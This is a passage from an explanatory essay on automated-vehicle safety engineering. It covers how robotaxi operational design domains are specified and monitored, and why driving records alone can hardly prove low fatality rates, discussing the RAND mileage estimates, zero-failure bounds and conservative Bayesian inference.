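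In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) tried something similar on a small scale, for a system that parks cars. They began with numerical limits on rain, fog, light and speed. Because the system can fail in simulation even when every limit is satisfied, they used a decision tree, an algorithm that learns if-then rules from data, to redraw the limits. For one range of sun angle and visibility, the learned rules place vehicle lighting of up to 60.48 lux inside the domain and anything brighter outside it. Few engineers would have guessed that more light could take a car out of its domain, which supports Ryan and McDermid's point about human expectations. But the result is fragile, since two of the published rules overlap and contradict each other. The method also could not produce a rule about murals,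 because it redraws limits only for attributes that the engineers supplied.

The intended and de facto domains may also differ because a network learns from examples rather than from a specification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on aircraft that land by camera, notes that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. The limits they later write for the whole system, such as a maximum crosswind for an aircraft, may not match the limits of the training data.

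Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers attribute too much of the difficulty to machine learning, when much of it comes from the open world and would affect any automated vehicle. In their example, a vehicle approaches a row of parked cars as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The developer's specification does not mention hidden areas that may contain pedestrians, so the vehicle could pass the parked cars too fast whether it runs on hand-written rules or a neural network. Once engineers add hidden areas to the specification, they can label them in the training images and require the vehicle to respond to them.

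In this case a better human description removes a real hazard, so a developer still has reason to refine it. Ryan and McDermid's warning applies when a developer treats the longer description as evidence about how the network behaves. Neither paper measures how many failures come from an incomplete description and how many from the network, so neither shows where a developer should put most of its effort.

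### Three viewpoints on the unknown

*Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) points out that the standards are usually read from the engineers' viewpoint, and that the vehicle and each machine-learning model have unknowns of their own. A condition counts as known for a model if the model can identify it, and for the vehicle if the vehicle can interpret it correctly using all its sensors and software. A condition that confuses the camera network therefore might not confuse the vehicle, which may have other sensors.

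| Condition | Engineers | Whole vehicle | Camera model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in a city where it hardly ever falls, so nobody trained the vehicle for it | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| A pedestrian in clothing absent from the camera model's training images, whom the vehicle detects by lidar (laser ranging) | Known | Known | Unknown |
| An object that no engineer thought of, but which the model identifies correctly anyway | Unknown | Known | Known |
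| A pedestrian in a reflective costume of a kind nobody has considered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The third row is possible because models can generalise, which means giving the right output for inputs unlike any in their training data. Madala and Do are not quite consistent about this. They first state that anything the engineers do not know about is also unknown to the vehicle and the model, but then allow that generalisation can sometimes deal with it. The second statement fits experience better, since a network trained on thousands of pedestrians will probably detect one carrying a cello even if no engineer considered that case.

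They also distinguish unknown unknowns from "unknown knowns", where the knowledge exists but goes unused. A model may detect a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same pedestrian in the next. A vehicle's lidar may detect someone its cameras miss, but the software discards the lidar result because it gives priority to the cameras. Engineers may know that pedestrians differ in skin colour but assume, without checking, that the detector works equally well for everyone. In each case, a team could fix the problem without discovering anything new about the world.

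The three viewpoints help explain why the three domains differ. The engineers' knowledge shapes the intended domain, while the vehicle's abilities determine the capability domain. Reviewing the engineers' list will not reveal the snow problem in the first row, because snow is already on the list. Madala and Do illustrate their scheme with invented examples and do not test it on a real vehicle, so it shows where to look for unknowns but not how many there are.

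### Monitoring the boundary on the road

Developers mainly address these mismatches with ODD monitoring, which aims to keep the de facto domain inside the intended one. The first step is to measure each attribute. The robotaxi gets its location from satellite positioning, the speed limit from a map and the rainfall from a windscreen sensor. Shakeri notes that methods for measuring driving conditions remain largely unstandardised, so two companies could both set a limit of "no more than 5 mm of rain per hour" and stop their vehicles in different weather.

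The second step, comparing the measurements with the specification, is the easiest to get right, provided that the measurements are correct. *VeriODD* (2025) presents a tool that automates this comparison for longer specifications. The tool translates the written ODD and a description of current conditions into logical formulas, then uses a standard solver to determine whether the conditions fall within the ODD. It can also find contradictions within the ODD itself.

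A vehicle that waits until the comparison fails may have left it too late, so some designs also forecast. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) estimates the probability of leaving the domain a few time steps ahead, and issues a warning when

Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ) > c

Here Gₜ₊ₖ stands for the conditions k steps from now, 𝒢 for the set of permitted conditions, Dₜ for the data up to the present and c for a threshold. Crossing a low threshold triggers a standard warning, and crossing a higher one triggers a critical warning. The scheme is meant for cars with a driver who can take over. A robotaxi might instead refuse new passengers after a standard warning and look for somewhere to stop after a critical one.

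The model treats each reading as the true state plus random noise. That suits a rain sensor whose readings are sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low. The waxed windscreen makes every reading too low, so averaging many of them would not reveal the error.

The last step is to respond. The vehicle may be able to continue with reduced functions, for instance at a lower speed. Otherwise it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. It also has to avoid repeatedly stopping and starting near the boundary. One ordinary engineering solution is to set two limits, so that the robotaxi stops when rain exceeds 5 mm per hour and resumes only after rain has stayed below 4 mm per hour for ten minutes.

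### When stopping is itself a risk

A stationary vehicle can still do harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) point to many reports of robotaxis in San Francisco interfering with emergency responders. Often the vehicle had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely, and it got in the responders' way without having crashed or driven dangerously.

UL 4600, a standard from the American standards body UL, covers the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It allows a developer to exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but the developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk (UL, 2023). For example, a developer that excludes unpaved roads without lane markings argues in the safety case that the map leaves out all such roads. The safety case must also cover paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing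 while traffic still uses them.

In UL's weather example, a developer who excludes snow from the intended domain still has to deal with unforecast snow during a trip. The developer argues in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that such snow is rare enough in that location for the extra risk of these stops to be acceptable.

Suppose, for illustration, that unforecast snow catches a fleet of 100 robotaxis twice a year, and every vehicle stops in its lane each time. That makes 200 stops a year. If one such stop in 10,000 leads to a serious crash, the company should expect 0.02 serious crashes a year, or one every 50 years. If unforecast snow catches the fleet 20 times in one winter, the expected number for that year rises to 0.2. The argument therefore depends on how often such snow will catch the fleet and how dangerous the stops are, and the company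 needs evidence for both.

Without this requirement, a developer could exclude every difficult condition from the document and claim that the vehicle is safe under the remaining conditions, even though the vehicle still encountered the excluded ones on real streets.

### Testing a general-purpose model as a sensor

The monitor must detect every condition in the specification, and building a separate detector for each of several hundred conditions would be slow and expensive. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text, could detect these conditions without any training for the task.

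The researchers collected 2,320 photographs from public platforms, ten for each of 232 concepts: 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as hard-to-read signs. They left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already exist for them. They chose images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight. Because they gave each image only one correct label, they could measure recall, the share of conditions present that a model finds, but not how often it reports conditions that are absent.

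The wording of the instructions strongly affected GPT-4o's recall, which was 0.40 when the model received all 232 labels as one plain list. The best method raised recall to 0.73 by dividing the task among five prompts, each written for an expert in one category and asking for step-by-step reasoning. It used over 24,000 tokens (units of text) per image, in addition to processing the image five times, which would be a heavy load for a continuous check on a moving vehicle. Two methods that first asked for an intermediate judgement, such as the type of road, or asked the model to reconsider its answer did worse than the plain list.

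Ünal and colleagues then used the best prompts to compare four models. They also tested the models on Mapillary Vistas, an existing set of street images with fewer, more common categories. Its annotations let them measure precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct.

| Model | Recall, 232 concepts | Recall, Mapillary Vistas | Precision, Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
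| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

With a recall of 0.73, the best model missed more than a quarter of the conditions, even in photographs chosen for their clarity. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score for weather, the category that matters most to the robotaxi's rain limit, at 0.77. The higher scores on Mapillary Vistas mostly reflect its easier categories. Precision matters too, because a false alarm can make a vehicle stop needlessly, which the researchers note is a hazard in dense traffic. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most objects in the second test, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong.

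Ünal and colleagues conclude that these models are not reliable enough to serve alone as an on-board ODD sensor. They consider the models more promising for tasks such as checking a route before vehicles use it, where people can correct mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the prompts gave every model a fixed list of terms, so even perfect scores would show only that a model can recognise conditions someone has already listed.

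### Conditions that no monitor was built to find

A monitor that checks only listed attributes cannot flag the foam, just as it could not flag the sofa. On the foam-covered street, the location and speed limit are permitted and no rain is falling. The software can classify the road surface only as dry, wet, standing water or ice, and it classifies the foam as "wet", so every check passes. More accurate sensors would not help, because the list has no entry for foam.

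Like the fallback for unforeseen causes, the monitor can still respond to an effect that it measures. If the robotaxi estimates its grip on the road by braking lightly, it will slow down on the foam. A mural that the software mistakes for a bus has no measurable effect, except perhaps a disagreement between camera and lidar.

A novelty detector instead compares each new input with the system's training data and gives a high score to inputs that are unlike it. The foamy street would probably score high, since few training images contain anything similar. In Madala and Do's terms, the detector turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown for the vehicle. The system cannot identify what is on the road, but it can detect that its normal interpretation may be unreliable.

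The robotaxi could then slow down and call for help. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design in which a monitoring system on the vehicle works with a remote control centre. When the system detects a problem it cannot resolve, it alerts a human operator, who takes over control and responsibility for safety. The vehicle takes both back only after the operator confirms that the problem is over. A person looking at the camera images can recognise foam even if it isn't listed in a taxonomy.

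It is hard to decide how unusual an input must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose the detector makes one check per second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. That is an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 360 an hour for a fleet of 100 vehicles. If the company raises the threshold to reduce them, the detector will miss more real hazards. Many unusual sights, such as the pedestrian with the cello, are harmless.

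A novelty detector can miss dangerous situations that involve only familiar things. The lorry carrying old traffic lights is a familiar vehicle carrying familiar objects, and it is dangerous because those objects resemble working signals. The detector measures how far an input differs from past data, which is only loosely related to how much harm a mistake would cause. Many novelty detectors are also learned components, so Ryan and McDermid's question about a component's actual domain applies to them as well.

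### Learning from surprises

If no monitor raises an alarm, the company can still learn from what happened. According to Madala and Do, UL 4600 suggests feedback loops that track unknowns so that developers can learn about them and change the design. The standard lists points that developers must consider in a safety case, but UL calls these lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. The standard also includes field data and changes in the environment, such as new types of object and new behaviour by road users, in the scope of the safety case.

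For the robotaxi, the loop might begin when a vehicle skids on the foam. An engineer examines the recording, adds "loose or slippery covering" to the list of road surfaces, collects images of it and retrains the classifier. The company then updates the specification and every monitor that depends on it. Nolte and colleagues (2025) add that if field evidence shows that developers underestimated a risk, the developers must reassess it and update the system, and in severe cases ground the fleet until they have fixed the problem. The written safety case has to change as well. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process in which developers begin the safety argument when design work starts and continue to revise it after deployment. Its example is an argument about how a vehicle responds when it leaves its ODD.

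Feedback from the first vehicle to meet the foam can protect only the vehicles that come after it. This is still a considerable benefit in a large fleet, because one unexpected encounter can be used to improve every other vehicle, but only if someone notices it. If fifty robotaxis cross the foam without skidding, the company may record fifty normal trips and learn nothing, even though the vehicles were outside their capability domain each time. Recording novelty alarms, hard braking and disagreements between sensors would reveal some of these cases.

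Madala and Do note that some surprises are very hard to reproduce. They say that because no developer can identify every unknown in advance, the standards concentrate on showing that unknowns are rare and that developers have a way of learning from them. A company can demonstrate its way of learning by documenting what it did after each surprise. To show that further surprises are rare, it has to estimate how often events it has not yet identified will occur, and much of its evidence will be miles in which nothing went wrong.

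## What driving without a crash proves about rare events

The company's robotaxis have driven 10 million miles without killing anyone, and the company wants to conclude that they rarely kill. The strength of this inductive argument depends on how low a death rate the company wants to establish. Deaths on ordinary roads are so rare that 10 million miles without one is very weak evidence that the robotaxis' death rate is as low.

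### Two doubts about induction

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from past to future. Such inferences depend on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Logic doesn't establish this, since we can imagine without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing people tomorrow. The future has resembled the past so far, but using that experience as a reason to expect more of the same already relies on the assumption. In 1912 Bertrand Russell illustrated the danger with a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

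Hume's doubt applies equally to everything, including brakes, bridges and bus drivers, so it gives nobody a reason to trust a robotaxi less than a bus. No test could remove it. Engineers can reasonably set it aside and assume that the world is regular.

The chicken's prediction would fail even in a perfectly regular world, because it had seen only feeding days. Farmers kill chickens in a predictable way, and a chicken that had watched several flocks for a few years could have worked out the pattern. Engineers have the same kind of doubt about a driving record, since the recorded miles may not include the condition that matters. Unlike Hume's doubt about whether the future will resemble the past, this one can be quantified. Given how rare an event is, a statistician can calculate how likely a record of a certain length is to miss it.

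### The zero-failure bound

Let r be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. If r is the same for every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the others, the chance of one clean mile is 1 − r. The chance of n clean miles in a row is therefore

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

where the approximation is very close when r is small. A vehicle with a high r is unlikely to produce a long clean record. To see which rates a clean record makes implausible, find the rate at which the chance of such a record is only 5%:

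e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n

At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/n. To claim a rate below r, it needs about 3/r clean miles.

For the robotaxi company's 10 million miles, the upper bound is 3 fatal crashes per 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the company's record is compatible with a vehicle nearly 30 times as deadly as a human driver. California requires only 50,000 test miles before deployment. Completing them without a fatal crash shows only that the rate is below about one fatal crash per 17,000 miles.

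Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the vehicle is 95% likely to be safe. To calculate that probability, the company would have to use Bayesian methods, which also require it to state what it believed about the failure rate before the driving began.

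A clean record is also the best case for a company. After one fatal crash, the distance needed to support the same claim rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r miles, and after two it rises to about 6.3/r. Safe fleets will often have a fatal crash within 3/r miles. A fleet whose true fatal crash rate is half of r has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one, and a fleet whose rate is a tenth of r has a 74% chance.

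### How many miles for fatal crashes

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark for deaths was the American rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They also set benchmarks for reported injuries and reported crashes, and asked three statistical questions about each.

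| What the test drive has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
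| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The top row is the zero-failure bound. The distances below it are much longer because a precise estimate needs events to count. Relative uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the count, so estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, it takes 8.8 billion miles of driving to observe 96 deaths.

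The bottom row adds the requirement that a fleet that really is 20% safer should have an 80% chance of passing. Without this requirement, the distance needed to test the death rate falls to 5 billion miles, but the safer fleet would fail the test half the time. Smaller improvements take more driving to demonstrate, and a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 vehicles, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. It would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion miles in about 500 years. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they release a vehicle.

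Kalra and Paddock based these figures on all American driving because they had in mind vehicles that can drive anywhere. The robotaxi keeps to city streets with limits up to 40 mph, so it should be compared with people driving on those streets in similar weather. If people died there at half the national rate, the company would need about 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Kalra and Paddock also counted deaths rather than fatal crashes. Fatal crashes are a little rarer because some kill several people, so it takes a little more driving to show that the robotaxi has them no more often than human drivers do.

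They also treated the human rate as known and fixed, though they pointed out that it is neither. It had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and they thought it might keep falling, but it has not fallen much since. American regulators put the rate at 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025, according to Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026). Potter reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than that year's full rate, at 1.05, so the full rate for 2026 may end up higher. The zero-failure distance is 272 million miles at a rate of 1.10 and 294 million at 1.02, so the RAND figure is still about right.

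### The objection from larger fleets

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, calls the 400-year figure for a hundred vehicles to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He imagines 100,000 vehicles that each drive for an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 mph, and would cover the distance in 14 years. By the same arithmetic, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months.

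Jones is right that large fleets make the statistics feasible. But Kalra and Paddock's conclusion was about proving safety before release, and a company with 100,000 vehicles on public roads has already released them. The public then bears the risk while the company collects the evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) similarly warns that it may be impossible to measure the safety of these vehicles accurately until a great many are in use.

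Jones also objects that human drivers would be at fault in many of the deaths. A company could reasonably count only the crashes its vehicles cause, but it would then have to count human crashes the same way. Human drivers cause fewer crashes than they are involved in, so the human rate would be lower and the distance needed would go up.

Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist whom Jones quotes defending the RAND study, concedes that the study's assumption that the vehicle and its use stay the same is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because it shows how much evidence a safety claim would need under the best possible conditions. A company that claims safety without even that much evidence is claiming too much.

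### Ultra-high reliability

Strigini had published the argument long before anyone applied it to cars. Two 1993 papers, one from NASA and one from City University in London, examined whether testing could ever show that software was reliable enough for tasks on which lives depend. In the NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. They calculate that showing a rate of one failure in 100 million hours takes more than 100 million hours of testing.

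Human driving falls just short of that category. At 25 mph, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.8 deaths in 10 million hours. A robotaxi ten times as safe would be well inside it, but the company would need to drive about 2.7 billion miles without a death to prove this. In the 2021 talk *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini notes that some people want vehicles to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers. Proving that a vehicle is 100 times as safe would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

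Both papers from 1993 consider ways around the problem and find that they fail. One way is to extrapolate from past improvement. The robotaxi company fixes its software after each surprise, and surprises become rarer, so it might project that trend forward to the safety level it wants. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. By the sixth bug, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1%. Extending the trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour runs, they estimated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would have taken about 340,000 years of running to detect.

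Littlewood and Strigini explain in the City University paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why fixing faults has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so programmers fix them first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the system less. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Similarly, the robotaxi does improve as its developers deal with common surprises, but that progress is a poor guide to how long the rare ones will take to appear.

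Another way to reduce the testing needed is to multiply the failure rates of separate parts. Suppose the robotaxi's cameras miss a pedestrian in one hour out of 10,000, and so does its lidar. If the two fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. The company could support each sensor's figure with about 30,000 hours of testing without a miss, then calculate the combined rate.

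Different sensors may not fail independently. Heavy spray from a lorry, for example, can blind the cameras and the lidar together. Littlewood and Strigini argue that some inputs are harder than others, so when one component fails on an input, another becomes more likely to fail on it too, even if different teams built them. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In his talk, Strigini applies the point to automated vehicles, saying that different sensors clearly help but nobody knows how many of the situations that defeat one also defeat another. Measuring a rare overlap directly would take about as much driving as the company was trying to avoid.

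Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held after two decades. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. Faster computers had raised it by letting developers simulate far more operation than they could observe, but the main doubt then became whether the simulation could be trusted. Even if the robotaxi company simulates a billion miles, the vehicle won't encounter foam unless someone has programmed it into the simulator.

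### One rare condition

A hypothetical hazard shows how this looks from inside a company. Occasionally, a thin steel cable sags across a city street at windscreen height, and the company's robotaxis have sensors that cannot detect it. The fleet meets such a cable once per 100 million miles on average, and half of these encounters kill one person. Nobody at the company has thought of cables, and the vehicles are otherwise perfect.

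Over 100 million miles, the expected number of encounters is one, so the chance of having none is e^(−1), or 37%. The expected number of deaths is 0.5, so the chance of having none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The same formula gives the figures for other distances.

| Miles driven | Chance of never meeting a cable | Chance of no deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% | 95% | 0.05 |
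| 100 million | 37% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 275 million | 6% | 25% | 1.4 |
| 1 billion | less than 0.01% | 0.7% | 5 |

At 100 million miles, a clean record is the most likely outcome. The company's engineers could examine every mile in good faith and find nothing wrong. But the hazard was present from the start, and by a billion miles it will have killed about five people.

The sample for judging what the vehicle does when it meets a cable is the number of cables the fleet has met, which is about one after 100 million miles. Engineers learn nothing about cables from another million miles on clear streets, except that cables are uncommon. There is a 24% chance that the fleet will have met at least one cable in the first 100 million miles without anyone dying. A broken windscreen or a scraped roof may be the most valuable item in the whole record, if somebody asks what caused it.

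The cable alone kills 0.5 people per 100 million miles, a little under half the American rate, so the vehicle would still be safer than a human driver. With two or three more hazards like it, the vehicle would no longer be safer, and the clean record does not rule them out.

### Where the assumptions fail

The zero-failure bound depends on a constant failure rate, independent miles, unchanged software and unchanged conditions. A commercial fleet violates all four assumptions, though some violations matter more than others.

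The bound tolerates a crash rate that varies from mile to mile well. A mile at noon on a dry street is safer than a mile at night in the rain, but as long as the miles remain independent, the chance of a clean record depends only on the average rate, so the bound holds for the average. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept the constant-rate model as a reasonable approximation in many practical cases.

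The average can mislead when a company applies it to only some of its driving. Suppose the robotaxis have completed 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles were in rain at night. Those 2.75 million miles alone support only an upper bound of 109 deaths per 100 million miles, about 100 times the human rate. If the company then extends its evening service and rain at night rises to 10% of its miles, the fleet's overall death rate could be ten times the human rate without contradicting the record.

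Miles are not independent either, because vehicles in one city share its weather and all run the same software. This weakens Jones's reply about larger fleets. His 100,000 vehicles would finish 275 million miles in just over five months. If the city has a dangerous kind of flood once every five years on average, there is about a 92% chance that none happens in that time. When one does come, it may catch thousands of vehicles in one afternoon. Adding vehicles gets the company more miles, but it still has to wait years to see such floods. For hazards that arrive with storms, festivals or power cuts, the sample size is closer to the number of those events than to the number of miles.

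Read strictly, the bound applies to one version of the system, so each software update resets the mileage count to zero. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 vehicles would drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If its developer issued an update every month, each version's record could show, at best, that its death rate was no more than about 150 times the human rate.

Treating an upgraded vehicle as one with no experience at all is too strict for most purposes. In his talk, Strigini says this would seem crazy, and then asks how much the earlier driving does prove. Zhao, Salako and colleagues describe one argument for counting the earlier driving. A vehicle may have a simple safety subsystem that only brings it to a safe stop. If that subsystem stays the same and prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. They caution that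 a changed driving system makes different mistakes, which the subsystem also has to catch.

Most updates probably make the vehicle safer, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on the harm a faulty fix can do. For instance, the robotaxi company might stop its vehicles braking for blown plastic bags by programming the software to ignore small, light objects, and the new version might then ignore a child's hand waving from behind a parked car. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a developer has to run the software for a long time without a failure to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note that the company will have to redesign something after a fatal crash, so the data that include the death will describe the old design.

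Conditions change most visibly when the service moves to a new place. Littlewood and Strigini say that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could measure how demanding each environment was.

Suppose the robotaxis move to a second city, where old overhead wiring makes sagging cables ten times as common. The company changes only the location line in its specification, since the streets still have speed limits up to 40 mph and the rain is no worse. The vehicle now kills 5 people per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. The company's claim about the first city was true, and 275 million clean miles there may have supported it, but neither makes the vehicle safe in the second city.

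Conditions change even for a fleet that stays in the same area. Strigini lists differences between day and night and between summer and winter, and long-term trends such as the growing share of automated vehicles on the road. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians may also learn that robotaxis always give way and begin to move out in front of them, in which case the fleet's own success would have changed the conditions in which it built up its safety record.

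### Frequent events in a stable domain

Induction usually works for events that happen often, in conditions that stay much the same. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and tyre makers predict wear from past wear. The RAND figures support this for reported crashes, which are about 170 times as frequent as deaths. Driving 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough to show that a fleet's crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and 65 million miles will usually be enough to reveal a rate 20% lower.

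The sample also includes most of the conditions that affect such events. A robotaxi fleet passes through the same junctions thousands of times a week, in light rain and in sunshine, behind buses and beside cyclists. If its vehicles often misjudged a right turn across traffic, the company would soon know. Comparisons with human drivers are harder because people fail to report many minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true number of human crashes is about twice the reported number, so a company that logs every scrape cannot fairly compare its total with police reports. Better record-keeping can solve that problem.

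The reply fails when someone uses frequent events to predict rare ones. The United States has about one death for every 170 reported crashes. If the same ratio held for robotaxis, a fleet with half as many crashes would cause half as many deaths, and the company could prove its safety with a few million miles.

That ratio may not hold for a robotaxi. Human drivers have many minor crashes because they glance at a phone or misjudge a parking space, and a robotaxi may avoid nearly all of these. Its fatal crashes may have different causes, such as driving at 40 mph into a cable it cannot see. A low rate of minor crashes would then show how well it handles parking spaces and slow traffic, but not whether it can avoid cables. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about statistical models of software. Tests can show that a model is accurate for moderately reliable systems, but this gives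 little reason to trust it for ultra-reliable ones, where such tests aren't possible.

A company that wants to make a claim about deaths before its fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles therefore needs other evidence. It usually has some from checking the vehicle's design, testing its parts and building in precautions before putting it on the road. In the mailing-list exchange, Strigini's own criticism of the RAND calculation is that it ignores this evidence and assumes the developer knew nothing about the vehicle when it first went on the road.

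## How much confidence past safe driving can add

Bayesian statistics lets the robotaxi company use evidence from before its vehicles went on the road. The company starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate based on design reviews, component tests and simulation. After some driving, it multiplies each rate's prior probability by the chance that a vehicle with that rate would have produced the driving record. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

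The arithmetic is easier to follow for an event more common than a death. Suppose the company wants to show that its vehicles get stuck no more than once in 1,000 miles. Its engineers aimed for once in 10,000 miles, and the company is 90% confident that they succeeded. Imagine 1,000 designs that have all passed the same checks as the robotaxi. Of these, 900 meet the engineers' goal, and the other 100 get stuck once in 1,000 miles or slightly more often. Each design then drives 830 miles.

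| | Stuck once in 10,000 miles | Stuck once in 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Designs at the start | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of 830 miles without getting stuck | 92% | 44% |
| Designs that finish without getting stuck | 828 | 44 |

Of the 872 designs with a clean record, 828 (95%) are good. If the robotaxi drives 830 clean miles, the company can raise its confidence from 90% to 95%. The zero-failure bound would require about 3,000 clean miles for 95% confidence, because it doesn't take the earlier checks into account.

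### Conservative Bayesian inference

The example allowed only two failure rates, but a real prior has to assign probabilities across every possible rate. No design review can justify a whole curve of probabilities. Statisticians often pick a curve that is mathematically convenient. That choice can determine the result when there have been no failures, though it hardly matters when there have been thousands.

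Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks the assessor for much less. Zhao and colleagues applied it to road testing in 2019, and Zhao and colleagues extended the work in 2020. The method has four steps:

1. State only the beliefs that the evidence supports. In their example there are two. The assessor has a certain confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The assessor is also sure that the rate is not below some tiny floor, since a tyre can burst on a vehicle with perfect software.
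2. Consider every prior that fits these beliefs. There are infinitely many.
3. For each prior, work out the posterior confidence that the rate is no higher than the required rate, p, after n clean miles.
4. Report the lowest confidence found.

Nobody has to search through the priors one by one, because Zhao and colleagues proved which is the worst. It puts all of θ exactly on the goal and all the remaining doubt just above the required rate. The lowest confidence is then

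θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The 1,000 imaginary designs followed this formula, with θ at 0.9, ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000. That prior is the worst because designs that only just miss the requirement are the hardest to detect. If the 100 bad designs instead had a rate of once in 100 miles, only 0.02% of such vehicles would complete 830 clean miles, so the record would remove almost all doubt.

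For deaths, Zhao and colleagues used the human rate from the RAND study as the required rate and set the goal at one hundredth of that. The table gives the clean miles needed for 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. They published the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from their formula.

| Confidence, before any road driving, that the goal has been met | Clean miles needed |
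|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who gave the goal even odds would need close to the classical requirement of 275 million miles. The reduction to 69 million depends entirely on a remarkable prior belief. Before the first mile on a public road, the assessor has to be 90% sure that the vehicle is 100 times as safe as a human driver. The 69 million miles then add only five percentage points of confidence.

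### Where the prior confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence in the vehicle's safety on the simple subsystem that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can check a small conventional program far more thoroughly than a neural network. An assessor could then ask what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. But in 2019 they wrote that justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from automated vehicles was an "unsolved problem".

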